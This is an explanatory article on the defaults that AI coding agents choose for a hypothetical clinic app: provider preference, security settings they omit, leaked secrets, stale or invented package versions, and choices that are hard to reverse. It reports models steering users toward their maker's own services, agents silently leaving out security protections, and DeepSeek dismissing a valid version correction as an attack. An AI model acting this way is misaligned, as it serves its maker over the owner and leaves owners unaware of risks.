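Several companies that make models also sell databases, file storage and other services that apps need. Researchers call a model's tendency to choose its maker's own services vertical integration bias, or provider preference. Counting picks alone can't establish this bias. A Google model might often choose Google's speech service because the service is good, and Zhang and colleagues found that models from several unrelated companies chose it too.

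Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, addressed this problem by comparing models tied to a service provider with untied ones. Their benchmark, VIBench, consists of 20 Python programming tasks that can each be done with services from several providers. For file storage, for example, a model could use Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or IBM. The researchers tested ten models with ties to one of these providers, counting Microsoft and OpenAI as a single provider. Three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, with no known ties to the providers, served as controls.

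The researchers divided each task into four smaller ones and presented each of those in three ways: as a description, as a partly written program to complete, and as a description with a list of the available services. Every model answered each version five times, which produced 15,600 pieces of code. A program then identified the provider from the names of libraries and services in the code. If the code used two providers, each got half the credit. The score for each tied model is:

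provider preference = model's rate of choosing its own provider − controls' average rate of choosing that provider

Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in 47.0% of its answers. The three controls chose Google in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9%, an average of 28.2%. Gemini's score is the difference, +18.8 percentage points. If Google's services were better for these tasks, the controls should have chosen them more often too, and the score would have been closer to zero.

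The researchers then gave the same tasks, as part of a ten-file project, to the models that could work as agents. Four of the files matched the four smaller tasks, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Model | Provider | Score when writing code directly | Score when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
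| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |

In direct writing, six of the ten models had positive scores too large to attribute to chance, and two had clearly negative scores. Amazon's two models leaned in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide policy of promoting Amazon's own services.

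All seven models that worked as agents favoured their own provider, and for six of them the preference was significantly stronger than in direct writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the controls in direct writing, but considerably more often as an agent. Copying an early choice from file to file would make each project more uniform, but would not by itself make a model choose its own provider more often on average. Catal and colleagues also had three models write the whole ten-file project in a single reply. Nova Pro then chose Amazon 23.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% when it worked as an agent. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.4 Mini (37.9% in a single reply and 43.5% as an agent). Working step by step seems to strengthen the preference in some models, but the experiment doesn't show why.

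Listing the alternatives did not reliably help. In direct writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from +30.9 to −3.5 when the alternatives were listed, but Nova Pro went from +4.9 to +16.8. In agentic work, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about +39 either way, while Nova Pro fell from +51.0 to +10.6. An owner who asks to see the options therefore can't assume that the agent's recommendation is neutral.

The baseline is imperfect because the three controls have their own tendencies. The researchers repeated the calculation with every possible subset of the controls, and each significant positive result stayed positive. They make no claim about intent. A company may train its model on many good examples of its own services without meaning to promote them. The model may then write more reliable code for those services, so choosing them could be sensible. VIBench can't test this because its score records which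 provider the code uses, not how well the code works.

VIBench included no Anthropic model. The nearest evidence comes from Ong's comparison, which deliberately included two tool categories in which Anthropic or OpenAI had bought a product. Codex made Statsig, which OpenAI owns, its main pick in 27% of replies about feature flags. Claude Code never did, though it mentioned Statsig in 28% of its replies. Codex mentioned Anthropic's Bun in 73% of relevant replies but recommended it far less often than Claude Code did. Ignorance of the rival's product therefore doesn't explain the gaps. But without a third agent tied to neither company, we can't tell whether each agent favours its own company's product, avoids the other's, or differs for some unrelated reason.

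Catal and colleagues ran their main agentic tests in OpenCode, which works with models from many companies, so the model makers' own products did not affect the results. Those products can influence an agent's choices much more directly. OpenAI's Dots, which run continuously on their own cloud computers, launched in September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). The following month, Amplifying gave Dots and Meta's agent Muse the same request for an app. Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, OpenAI's own publishing service, which runs on technology from the hosting company Cloudflare. Muse built its own servers and databases and tried to open a temporary route to them from the internet, but did not finish publishing.

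Convenience is an obvious explanation for Dots' choice. OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes a service that lets users build, preview and publish an app inside ChatGPT. An agent with access to this service doesn't need to ask the owner to open an account elsewhere, enter payment details and copy over passwords. A clinic owner who wants patients to book by Friday would probably prefer a finished page on OpenAI's platform to an unfinished one on independent servers. The arrangement also benefits OpenAI, which now hosts the clinic's app as well as supplying the agent that built it.

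## What security settings and package versions do agents leave in place?

Once the clinic's app is online, strangers can reach it as easily as patients can. If the agent left out a security setting, the owner can usually add it in minutes at any point. But the longer the setting is missing, the more likely it is that someone will copy patient records, and adding it afterward won't undo that.

Suppose there is a 0.5% chance on any given day that someone finds the gap and copies the records. After *t* days:

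chance of a leak = 1 − 0.995^*t*

That comes to about 3% after a week and 84% after a year. The daily figure is made up, and the real one would depend on how much attention the app attracts. Still, fixing the gap in the first week avoids most of the risk, but someone has to know about the gap to fix it.

### Twelve apps from the same six prompts

In April 2026, Ong and Vikati tested what agents do about security when the user doesn't mention it (*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, 2026). They gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.4) six successive prompts, each adding features to the same web app. The prompts covered login, file uploads, search, administrator pages, signed messages from an outside service, and preparation for going online. They described the features in detail but did not mention how to protect stored passwords or whether to limit login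 attempts. Each agent built the app three times with FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times with Next.js, for a total of 12 sessions.

The researchers then ran 33 scripted tests against the finished apps. Twenty-five checked stated requirements, such as blocking ordinary users from the administrator pages. The other eight checked for protections not requested in the prompts.

| Protection not requested | Sessions that included it, out of 12 |
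|---|---|
| Login does not reveal which email addresses have accounts | 12 |
| Requests cannot reach files outside the intended folder | 12 |
| Search copes with a negative page number | 12 |
| App refuses very weak passwords | 3 |
| App slows or blocks repeated failed logins | 0 |
| Three security headers (one test each) | 0 |

Neither agent ever added security headers or a limit on failed logins, though both are small additions. Security headers are short instructions that tell a visitor's browser to apply stricter rules, such as never displaying the page inside another website. Without a limit on failed logins, a program can keep guessing a patient's password indefinitely.

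The choice of framework affected scores on the stated requirements much more than the choice of agent did. With FastAPI, Claude Code scored 96% in every session and Codex 92%. With Next.js, Claude Code averaged 73% and Codex 75%, and single sessions ranged from 56% to 92%.

FastAPI and the packages usually used with it include ready-made code for checking incoming data, receiving files and restricting which other websites may call the app. With Next.js, the agents had to write more of this code themselves, and they often got it wrong. Two of Claude Code's three Next.js apps accepted an uploaded .exe file, although the prompt allowed only two data formats. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the 23-point gap to six tests that FastAPI's ready-made parts handle, and the rest to weaker code that the agents wrote themselves. In their results, all six Next.js apps also failed a functional check,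 so some of the lost points may come from features that didn't work.

A framework's defaults can also weaken security. FastAPI automatically publishes a description of every address in the app and the data each one accepts. Both agents left this description public when they prepared the app for launch. An attacker can use it to learn what the app exposes without having to probe for it, though the description does not itself give them access.

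The agents differed more in how they built the login. According to the report's session-by-session table, which does not quite match its prose, Claude Code scrambled stored passwords with the bcrypt package in all six of its sessions, while Codex used functions built into the programming language in all six of its sessions. Both methods are sound. For login tokens, the signed pieces of text that show a user has logged in, Claude Code used an existing library every time. Codex used a library in three sessions and wrote its own code in two, and the sixth is unclear. Ong and Vikati found weaknesses in the Python version of this hand-written code, including a failure to check the signing method specified in a token. A clinic with a hand-written login would need someone who could spot such an omission.

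The researchers ran several automatic scanners that check code for known mistakes and packages for known flaws, and the scanners found nothing in any session. Such scanners look for faulty lines of code, and a login page with no limit on attempts may not contain any. The researchers found the public description of the app only by sending requests to the running program.

Three sessions per combination are enough to show a habit as consistent as using bcrypt, but too few to measure small differences. The prompts also included security instructions that the clinic owner's lacked. One included an instruction to let users see only their own records, and another included one to hide technical error messages. An agent asked only for "a booking app with login" has to think of both without being told.

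*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers newer evidence from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. It compared pull requests from five coding agents with those from people and found no class of vulnerability that was clearly more common in the agents' code. Running text as program code, a dangerous practice, appeared in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of people's. These results are good evidence against the idea that agents write unusually faulty code. They are weaker evidence about what agents leave out, and a pull request usually changes an existing project whose security settings someone has already chosen.

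### Row-level security and the Moltbook leak

The most serious omission for a clinic would be a missing rule about who may read which record. Row-level security is a feature of PostgreSQL, and so of Supabase, that attaches such a rule to a table and applies it to every request. For the table of appointments, the rule could be:

return a row only if its patient ID = the ID of the person logged in

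A patient who asks for all appointments then gets only their own, even if the app's code has a mistake in it.

In many apps, a program on a server adds another safeguard by receiving the request from the patient's browser and deciding what to fetch from the database. A browser-only app has no such program. Supabase lets the browser query the database directly, with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Supabase intends this key to be public, and with the right rules it does little more than identify the project. Without those rules, anyone who has the key can read the tables. Claude Code usually picked Supabase for the browser-only app in Amplifying's February survey, so many owners could end up depending on these rules.

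Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in early 2026, used a Supabase database without working row-level security. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" and had left that to AI. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, which sells cloud security, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the database's address and public key within minutes. They requested three records from the table of agents and received the agents' secret keys. With row-level security working, they would have received an empty list or an error.

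The researchers mapped about 4.75 million records, including 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and 1.5 million keys that would each let a stranger take over an agent's account. The researchers could also rewrite other people's posts.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's team secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. The researchers then found that they could still edit posts, and later found more tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses. The team closed the last gap at 01:00, less than three hours after the report. Row-level security works table by table, so each repair protected only the tables that someone had thought of.

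Moltbook could issue new keys, but it could not undo the exposure of private messages. Some of those messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the leak also endangered services that Moltbook didn't run. Wiz deleted the data it had collected, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, and attackers could have found it too.

Wiz traces the leak to one Supabase setting, row-level security, which was off. The founder's statement suggests that an agent created the tables without rules, though Wiz does not establish who or what left the setting off. Wiz proposes that AI assistants switch on row-level security whenever they build on Supabase. If someone then forgot to write rules for a table, PostgreSQL would return none of its rows to ordinary users. The clinic's patients would see an empty page, somebody would complain, and the agent would have an error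 to fix. Moltbook's missing rules caused no error because the site worked normally for everyone who used it as intended.

### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

An agent's working files can leak data too. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a new command, and the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, the first such answer creates a file called .claude/settings.local.json in the project's folder. Claude Code saves the approved command there, often word for word. If an approved command for checking a clinic's bookings includes the database password, the password can end up in the file as plain text.

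In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro searched for copies of this file on GitHub, where programmers store and publish code. The Japanese technology site IT Post gives a detailed account in *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026). News reports of the search used different totals, mainly because they counted different things:

| What Apiiro counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Public copies of the file | 104,185 |
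| Copies that contained at least one secret | 1,122 |
| Secrets in those copies | 1,379 |
| Further secrets in older versions, shared settings files, chat records and similar places | 1,160 |
| All secrets | 2,539 |
| Repositories (project folders) that held them | 1,994 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets, but that is the number of files. The parts add up to 2,539 if 1,379 is used instead.

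About 1% of the public copies contained a secret, but the risk rises as the user clicks "don't ask again" more often and approvals accumulate. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports secrets in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

Claude Code tries to keep the file private. When it first creates the file inside a repository, it sets Git, the program that tracks and shares the project's code, to ignore the file on that computer. This setting is not shared with the project, so it does not protect the file on a colleague's computer. It also does not protect a file created in a folder that only later becomes a repository.

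Boris Cherny of Anthropic replied that people had created and checked in the public copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories whose history Apiiro traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) that listed Claude as co-author had altered the file, which suggests that the agent often took part. Cherny also said that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and that his team was considering ways to prevent the problem, including a basic scan. He gave no date for a fix. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code was confirmed to save the full approved command in a project file by default.

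The secrets included 379 database passwords and 122 Supabase service keys, which bypass row-level security. One password gave full control of the database behind a medical records app. The files with secrets had been public for a median of 217 days. The owner of a leaked password has to change it, because deleting the file leaves the password in older versions and other people's copies.

Apiiro, which sells security products, counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format or appeared next to a public server's address. It did not try any of the credentials, so some may have been out of date. One organisation Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key still worked. An earlier search by the security company Lakera supports the general finding. Bdtechtalks reports in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* that Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages on npm,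 the public registry for JavaScript packages. It found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of the files held live credentials.

Two popular secret scanners missed many of Apiiro's cases. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, and 215 were flagged by neither. Scanners recognise keys with a distinctive format, but a password that someone made up can look like any other word in a command.

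Two studies differ on whether agents leak more secrets than people do. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, by the security company GitGuardian, found that developers who wrote code with Claude Code leaked secrets in public commits at twice the usual rate. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found passwords or keys written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Public commits include many projects that nobody reviews, which may explain part of the difference. People who rely on Claude Code may also have less experience than the average developer, so the doubled rate doesn't show that the tool caused the extra leaks. GitGuardian's result is more relevant to the clinic owner, who is inexperienced and has no one to review the project.

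### Which version to install

Package authors release new versions to add features and repair faults, so an agent has to settle on a version as well as a package. It can write the choice into the project's list of packages in several ways:

| Entry in the list | What a fresh installation fetches |
|---|---|
| numpy | the newest release |
| numpy>=1.26 | the newest release, as long as it is 1.26 or later |
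| pandas<3 | the newest release below version 3 |
| numpy==1.26.4 | exactly version 1.26.4 |

The last form, called pinning, ensures that the app gets the same code on every computer, but it keeps any flaw in that code until someone changes the number. Leaving the version open brings in fixes automatically, along with anything else the package's publisher releases. In March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 83 million weekly downloads, and published two versions containing a program for controlling other people's computers. A project pinned to an older version would not have downloaded them.

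Ong and Vikati report that neither agent pinned versions in their security test. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents and found that 75% of the packages the agents added came with a stated version. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Twist and Zhang counted any stated limit as a version, including open-ended ones such as ">=1.0", so a project can do well by their measure without pinning anything.

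Agents stated a version for every package they added in TypeScript and Go, but for only 47% in C#. The usual installation commands for npm and Go record a version automatically, which probably explains much of the difference. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a package, so the choice of version matters most at the start of a project, when the agent fills in the whole package list at once.

### Versions from memory

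A model's training ends months before anyone uses it, and packages keep changing in the meantime. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on recent models with 60 tasks that ask for a feature without mentioning a package, ten for each of six package sources. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. The researchers called a version stale if the project's dependency list ruled out the newest release, and they excluded runs in which the agent did not use the expected package.

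| Source of packages | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

For JavaScript and Python, the agents mostly used installation commands that look up the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents typed a version from memory. They wrote "v4" for a common component whose newest release was 7.0.1. If GitHub Actions is excluded, the share of stale versions falls to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek.

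That exception matters because Claude Code almost always picks GitHub Actions. The clinic's app is likely to run on up-to-date packages, while the service that tests and releases it uses old components. A label such as "v4" also doesn't guarantee the same code each time, because a component's publisher can attach it to different code later. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends naming the exact commit instead.

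An outdated version is not necessarily unsafe, and the agents chose some old versions deliberately. Both agents chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on an old version of Java. Other choices are harder to defend. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the newest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 and still wrote 9.7.0 "for predictability".

Sharma and colleagues built YUL to catch outdated package versions. It intercepts the agent's change to the package list, looks up the newest release and rejects an older one with a message that gives the replacement. With YUL running, 39 of the 42 runs in which Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version ended on the newest release, as did 52 of DeepSeek's 54. DeepSeek sometimes treated the message as a possible attack because it listed versions released after the model's training ended. In one run, its reasoning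 included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist".

Always taking the newest release is also risky. During the axios attack, the newest release could have been the malicious one, and a tool that checks only for newness would have directed an agent to it. Some teams therefore wait a few days before accepting an update, which leaves known flaws in place for longer.

### Agents' choices compared with people's

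*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people directly. The researchers collected 117,062 changes to package lists from pull requests in 2,807 popular projects, then checked whether each added or updated version had a publicly known flaw at the time.

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Added or updated packages with a known flaw | 2.46% | 1.64% |
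| Flawed choices for which a repaired version existed | 87% | 83% |
| Flawed choices that needed a major upgrade to repair | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a flaw | 826 | 1,975 |
| Changes that introduced a flaw | 924 | 659 |
| Net effect | −98 | +1,316 |

Agents picked flawed versions about one and a half times as often as people, though both did so rarely. The difference in the third row may matter more to an owner. A small update would usually fix people's flawed choices, but more than a third of the agents' needed a major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, which in most numbering schemes can break code that uses the package. We would expect this if agents wrote versions from memory, but Singla and colleagues did not test that explanation.

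The comparison of net effect is the weakest of these. Singla and colleagues warn that they do not know whether agents and people were doing the same kind of work, and their totals suggest the work differed. People's pull requests averaged nearly ten package changes each, and agents' fewer than two. If maintainers did the large clean-ups themselves and gave agents small features to build, people would remove more flaws even if both chose versions equally well.

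The counts also depend on method. Using the same collection of pull requests, Twist and Zhang found that agents added 2,128 packages, while Singla and colleagues' figures work out to about 24,000. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Both studies looked at agents from 2025, so Sharma and colleagues' tests are a better guide to current version choices, although they had no human group for comparison.

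### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. The name usually sounds plausible, like "numpyfast", an example from Sharma and colleagues. They cite a 2025 experiment by Spracklen and colleagues in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. Even among the leading models, at least 5.2% of the recommended packages did not exist. That rate is for models that wrote code without installing anything. An agent that tries to install "numpyfast" gets an error and can look for a real package instead.

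OWASP warns that attackers watch for package names that models invent and publish malicious packages under them. The agent's installation then succeeds instead of returning an error, and the attacker's code may run before the app starts. YUL blocks names that are missing from the public registry, but a name that an attacker has registered would pass that check. OWASP recommends checking a package's age, download count and maintainer before installing it, and automatically refusing packages younger than a set age. An agent can do these checks in seconds, but the clinic owner would probably see only a message that the installation had succeeded.

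## Which choices are hard to undo later?

Adding a missing security setting takes minutes, but replacing other defaults could take the clinic weeks. Five things make a default hard to reverse: a supplier that won't change a setting, data that can't be moved, outsiders who rely on the choice, code that calls one supplier's service in many places, and legal commitments. These arise at different times and need different precautions.

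### Settings the supplier fixes at creation

Some hosted services let customers choose a setting only when they create the database or account store. In Firestore, Google's hosted document database, the customer picks a location for each database, and nobody can change it afterward, according to Google Cloud's *Locations*. A customer who wants another location can create a second database there, but then has to move the records.

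In some older Google Cloud projects, setting up default file storage also fixed the location of the default Firestore database. Creating the storage also created an app on App Engine, Google's service for running web apps, and the app's location then applied to the database. An agent that set up storage for patients' photos in a clinic's app would also have fixed where the clinic's appointments database was located. Deleting the photo storage doesn't free the database from that location, because the customer can't delete the App Engine app. Google Cloud ended this link in October 2024 for projects that didn't yet have default storage or a default database.

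Amazon Cognito, the hosted login service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps accounts in a "user pool". According to AWS's *Updating user pool and app client configuration*, the owner of a pool can't later change whether people sign in with a username, an email address or a phone number. If the agent chose email and the clinic then finds that many of its older patients have only a phone, the clinic needs a new pool. The owner also can't change which details a person must give at registration, but this matters less because the clinic's own sign-up page can refuse a blank field.

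Suppliers sometimes relax these limits. For example, customers can now rename a Cognito pool, which they once couldn't do. An agent that relies on its training may therefore describe a limit that no longer exists, or miss one that does. An owner who asks it whether a choice can be changed later may well get a confident wrong answer. Tessl's *amazon-dynamodb*, a set of instructions for coding agents using Amazon's DynamoDB database, lists nine facts that language models are especially likely to get wrong. Two of them concern indexes, which are extra lookup tables that speed up searches. Once an index exists, nobody can change its key fields or which other fields are copied into it.

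Even a setting that the owner can change may be risky to change. When a program updates a Cognito pool, Cognito resets any omitted setting to its default, which can wipe out the email configuration. AWS's web console fills in the other settings, but an agent working from the command line has to read the current settings first and send them all back with the one change.

The main choice that can't be changed later in DynamoDB is the primary key, the field or pair of fields that identifies each record and determines which machine stores it. The customer sets the key when creating a table, and AWS's *Basic operations on DynamoDB tables* does not list it among the things an update can change. A different key requires a new table. In *Changing table scheme*, a question on AWS's help forum, a developer describes renaming a key field in a CloudFormation template, the file that defines what AWS builds,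 and running the deployment again. The developer then found all the old entries gone, apparently because CloudFormation had replaced the table with an empty one.

That project was still in early development, but the same edit would have been disastrous if the table had held a year of appointments. AWS documents two safeguards that can be set in the template. If the customer gives the table a fixed name, CloudFormation refuses any update that would require replacing it. Deletion protection, which is off by default, prevents any user or program from deleting the table.

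A team can change much of the rest of a DynamoDB table later. AWS's *Evolve your Amazon DynamoDB table’s data model* shows how to add fields, new types of record and new indexes while the app is running. The team can also change the billing method, the backups and the automatic expiry of old records without interrupting service. So a team that chooses the key carefully can give most other settings less thought.

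Amazon RDS, which hosts databases such as PostgreSQL, also lets customers turn on encryption only when they create a database, but AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* describes two workarounds. The customer can take a snapshot (a backup of the whole database), make an encrypted copy of it and restore that copy as a new database. Or the customer can build an encrypted duplicate alongside the running database and switch to it. With the first method, any bookings made after the snapshot have to be copied separately.

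While a database is empty, its owner can avoid most of these limits by deleting it and creating another. Most of these examples come from Amazon, but Claude Code usually picks PostgreSQL when the choice is left to it. PostgreSQL lets a team change a table's key in place, though the hosting provider may still not let the team change the region.

### Data that cannot move

Passwords are the usual example of what can make a login service hard to replace. A well-built login system stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to run forward and impractical to run backward. When someone logs in, the system hashes the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash. A new login service can accept the old passwords if it receives the hashes and supports the same calculation. If the old supplier won't export the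 hashes, nobody can reconstruct the passwords from the rest of the account data.

The clinic could then ask every patient to choose a new password, or run both services for a while. AWS recommends a version of the second approach in *How do I change the attributes of an Amazon Cognito user pool*. Customers who need to replace a Cognito pool create a new one with a "migration trigger", a small program that moves existing users across. When a patient who is missing from the new pool logs in, the program checks the password against the old pool. If the password is correct, the new pool creates the account with the same password.

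Patients notice nothing, but each account moves only when its owner logs in. If a fraction *m* of the remaining patients log in each month, then after *n* months:

share of accounts still in the old pool = (1 − *m*)^*n*

At 20% a month, 26% of accounts remain after half a year and 7% after a full year. Many of these belong to people who see a doctor once a year. The clinic has to keep the old service running for them or eventually send them a password reset.

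The clinic's hand-written login keeps its password hashes in the clinic's own database, so the owner can take them to a new service if that service accepts their format. This is an advantage of a default that is otherwise easy to criticise.

Encryption defaults can also make data harder to move. If nobody specifies a key for an encrypted RDS database, AWS uses one that it manages. Customers can't share snapshots encrypted with that key across AWS accounts. Suppose a freelancer used a coding agent to build the clinic's app in the freelancer's own account, and the freelancer and the clinic later stop working together. To hand over the backup, the freelancer first has to copy it using a different key. This takes little work, but the clinic can't do it without the freelancer's cooperation.

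Backups may also be incomplete. PostgreSQL offers "unlogged" tables, which are faster because the database skips its usual record of changes. AWS's *Encrypt an existing Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL DB instance* warns that snapshots do not restore the data in unlogged tables. If an agent had used one to speed up the waiting list, the list would be empty in the restored database, probably with no error.

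### What outsiders rely on

The sequential patient numbers are hard to replace because they appear in links already emailed to patients and in the laboratory's software, and the owner can't edit either. The usual remedy is a table that matches every old number to a new ID, so that old links and incoming test results still reach the right record. The clinic then has to maintain the table for as long as anyone uses the old numbers.

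It would have been easier to give each patient two IDs from the start, a sequential number for use inside the database and a random one for links, invoices and the laboratory. The owner could then renumber the database without having to tell anyone.

Cognito's limits can affect a customer's users as well as the customer. Cognito gives each user pool an ID that the customer can't change, so a new pool has a new ID. If patients have installed a phone app that contains the old ID, the app will keep contacting the old pool until they update it. The clinic, which only wanted to let people sign in by phone, then has to wait for hundreds of patients to install an update. AWS Amplify's *Usernames* notes that Cognito users also can't change their usernames after signing up, so a patient who used their surname and changed it when they married would still have the old one as their username.

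Switching a setting back also doesn't always undo the effects of changing it. DynamoDB can publish a running list of changes, called a stream, which other programs read to update a search index or send notifications. Tessl warns that a stream gets a new address each time someone switches it off and on again. Programs connected to the old address then stop receiving changes.

The format of a public interface also becomes hard to change once other software depends on it. If the laboratory's software expects the patient ID as a whole number, it may reject a result form whose ID contains letters. Adding a field is usually safe, but renaming or removing one can break software the clinic has never seen. Many teams put a version number in the interface's web address so old and new formats can run side by side. Adding the number takes minutes before the first partner connects, but the team still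 has to maintain the old version until the last partner stops using it.

### Code tied to one supplier

Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because leaving costs too much. Catal and colleagues draw on research into cloud services by Opara-Martins and colleagues (2016), who connect this dependence with fewer technology choices, poorer compatibility between systems and higher migration costs. Later studies of cloud systems that they cite trace it to four sources:

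- **Supplier-specific interfaces.** The code uses commands that only one supplier understands.
- **Limited portability.** The data or programs can't run elsewhere without conversion.
- **Incompatible services.** Two suppliers offer what looks like the same service, but it behaves differently.
- **Deployment tools.** The files that describe how to put the app online work with only one host.

This research concerns systems built by people, but an agent can create the same dependence in its first hour of work. A company usually knows which cloud supplier it has signed up with, but the clinic owner may not find out until the bill arrives.

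An app can be hard to move even when its database is portable. Supabase stores its records in PostgreSQL, so the clinic could move them to many other hosts. But a browser-only app also relies on Supabase's login, file storage and direct access from the browser, and its row-level security rules depend on that login. The owner would have to replace all of these to leave Supabase.

Moving to a different type of database takes more rewriting. PostgreSQL is a relational database, so it can combine several tables to answer one question, such as "which patients of Dr Lee missed an appointment in May?" DynamoDB can't combine tables, so the app has to fetch the pieces and put them together. Any calculations that ran inside the old database also have to move into the app's code. AWS's *Migrating to DynamoDB from a relational database* gives detailed instructions for moving records, but assumes that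 the customer has already built a new version of the app. An estimate based only on the data would leave out the work of building that version.

The standard precaution is to put all calls to a supplier in one shared file. The rest of the app uses a general function from that file, such as "save this document", and only the shared file contains code specific to the company that stores it. If 60 places in the code call the storage service directly, and each takes 15 minutes to change and test, leaving the supplier would take 15 hours for the code alone. With a shared file, it might take two hours. But the file takes some effort to write, and it tends to restrict the app to features that every supplier offers. It is probably worthwhile for file storage, which many companies sell, and less so for a service with no real alternative.

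### Legal commitments

Technical work can't always end an obligation the owner has already taken on. Some packages, for example, have licences that set conditions on the software built with them. The AGPL, an open-source licence, requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to offer its users the source code. The clinic may not mind, but if the owner later wants to sell the booking app to other clinics and keep its code secret, one AGPL package near the centre of the app could prevent that. The owner can replace the package in future versions, but may still owe the source code to people who used earlier ones.

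Similar obligations can apply to where data is stored. European data-protection law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and a clinic's contract with an insurer may name the country where records must stay. Moving the database there later makes future storage comply with the contract, but it doesn't undo any earlier breach.

Region names can be misleading. Firestore's European option for spreading a database over several regions keeps full copies in Belgium and the Netherlands and uses Finland to help coordinate them. That may satisfy a rule that records stay in the European Union, but it would not satisfy a contract that requires them to stay in Germany. For that, the clinic would need Frankfurt or Berlin. Those are single-region locations, for which Google promises 99.99% uptime instead of 99.999%, or about four minutes of permitted downtime a month instead of 26 seconds.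 A booking app can easily tolerate the difference, but the owner has to choose the location before the agent creates the database.

### Moving the clinic's live database

Suppose the clinic decides, after a year, to move its PostgreSQL database from the US to a host in its own country. The simplest method is to close the booking page for a weekend, copy everything and reopen on Monday. AWS also describes a method that lets users read records during the move but not change them. Moving without any closure takes more planning and often custom code, so it makes sense only if closing would cost more than the extra work, which is often not the case for a small clinic. A hospital that takes bookings day and night has less freedom to close.

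The team first lists every table and field and decides what each will become in the new database. If both hosts use PostgreSQL, most tables can stay as they are. The list also has to include access rules, scheduled reminders, uploaded files and any outside program that connects directly to the database, since these are easy to forget.

Next, the team changes the app so that it writes every new booking, change and cancellation to both databases. The old database remains the authoritative record, so if a write to the new one fails, the patient still gets the appointment and the app logs the failure for repair. If the IDs are sequential, the old database should assign them and the app should pass them to the new one. If each database assigns its own, one failed write can leave the same patient with ID 5,012 in the old database and 5,011 in the new one.

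The team can then copy the older records. *Migrating data between DynamoDB tables*, an engineer's guide, also sets up the flow of new changes before copying the existing items. If the team copied first, any booking made between the copy and the start of double writing would be missing.

Copying a live database can also bring back deleted records. Suppose that at 10:00 the copying program reads a patient's appointment. The patient cancels at 10:01, and the app deletes the appointment from the old database, but there is nothing to delete yet in the new one. At 10:02, the program writes its copy to the new database, which restores the cancelled appointment. One AWS method avoids this by allowing only new records during the copy, with no changes or deletions. Another copies everything first and then replays the old database's log of changes.

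The copying itself is quick for the clinic. At 1,000 records a second, its 200,000 records take a little over three minutes to copy, while 200 million would take more than two days.

The team then compares the databases. It can start by checking that the record counts match, but a better check compares individual fields, either for every record or for each record that someone opens. For example, both databases could hold 12,000 appointments, but the new one could show them all an hour late because it handles time zones differently.

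When the differences stop, the team switches the app to reading from the new database while still writing to both. If the laboratory connects directly to the database, it may need a new address and password, so the date of the switch also depends on the laboratory's schedule.

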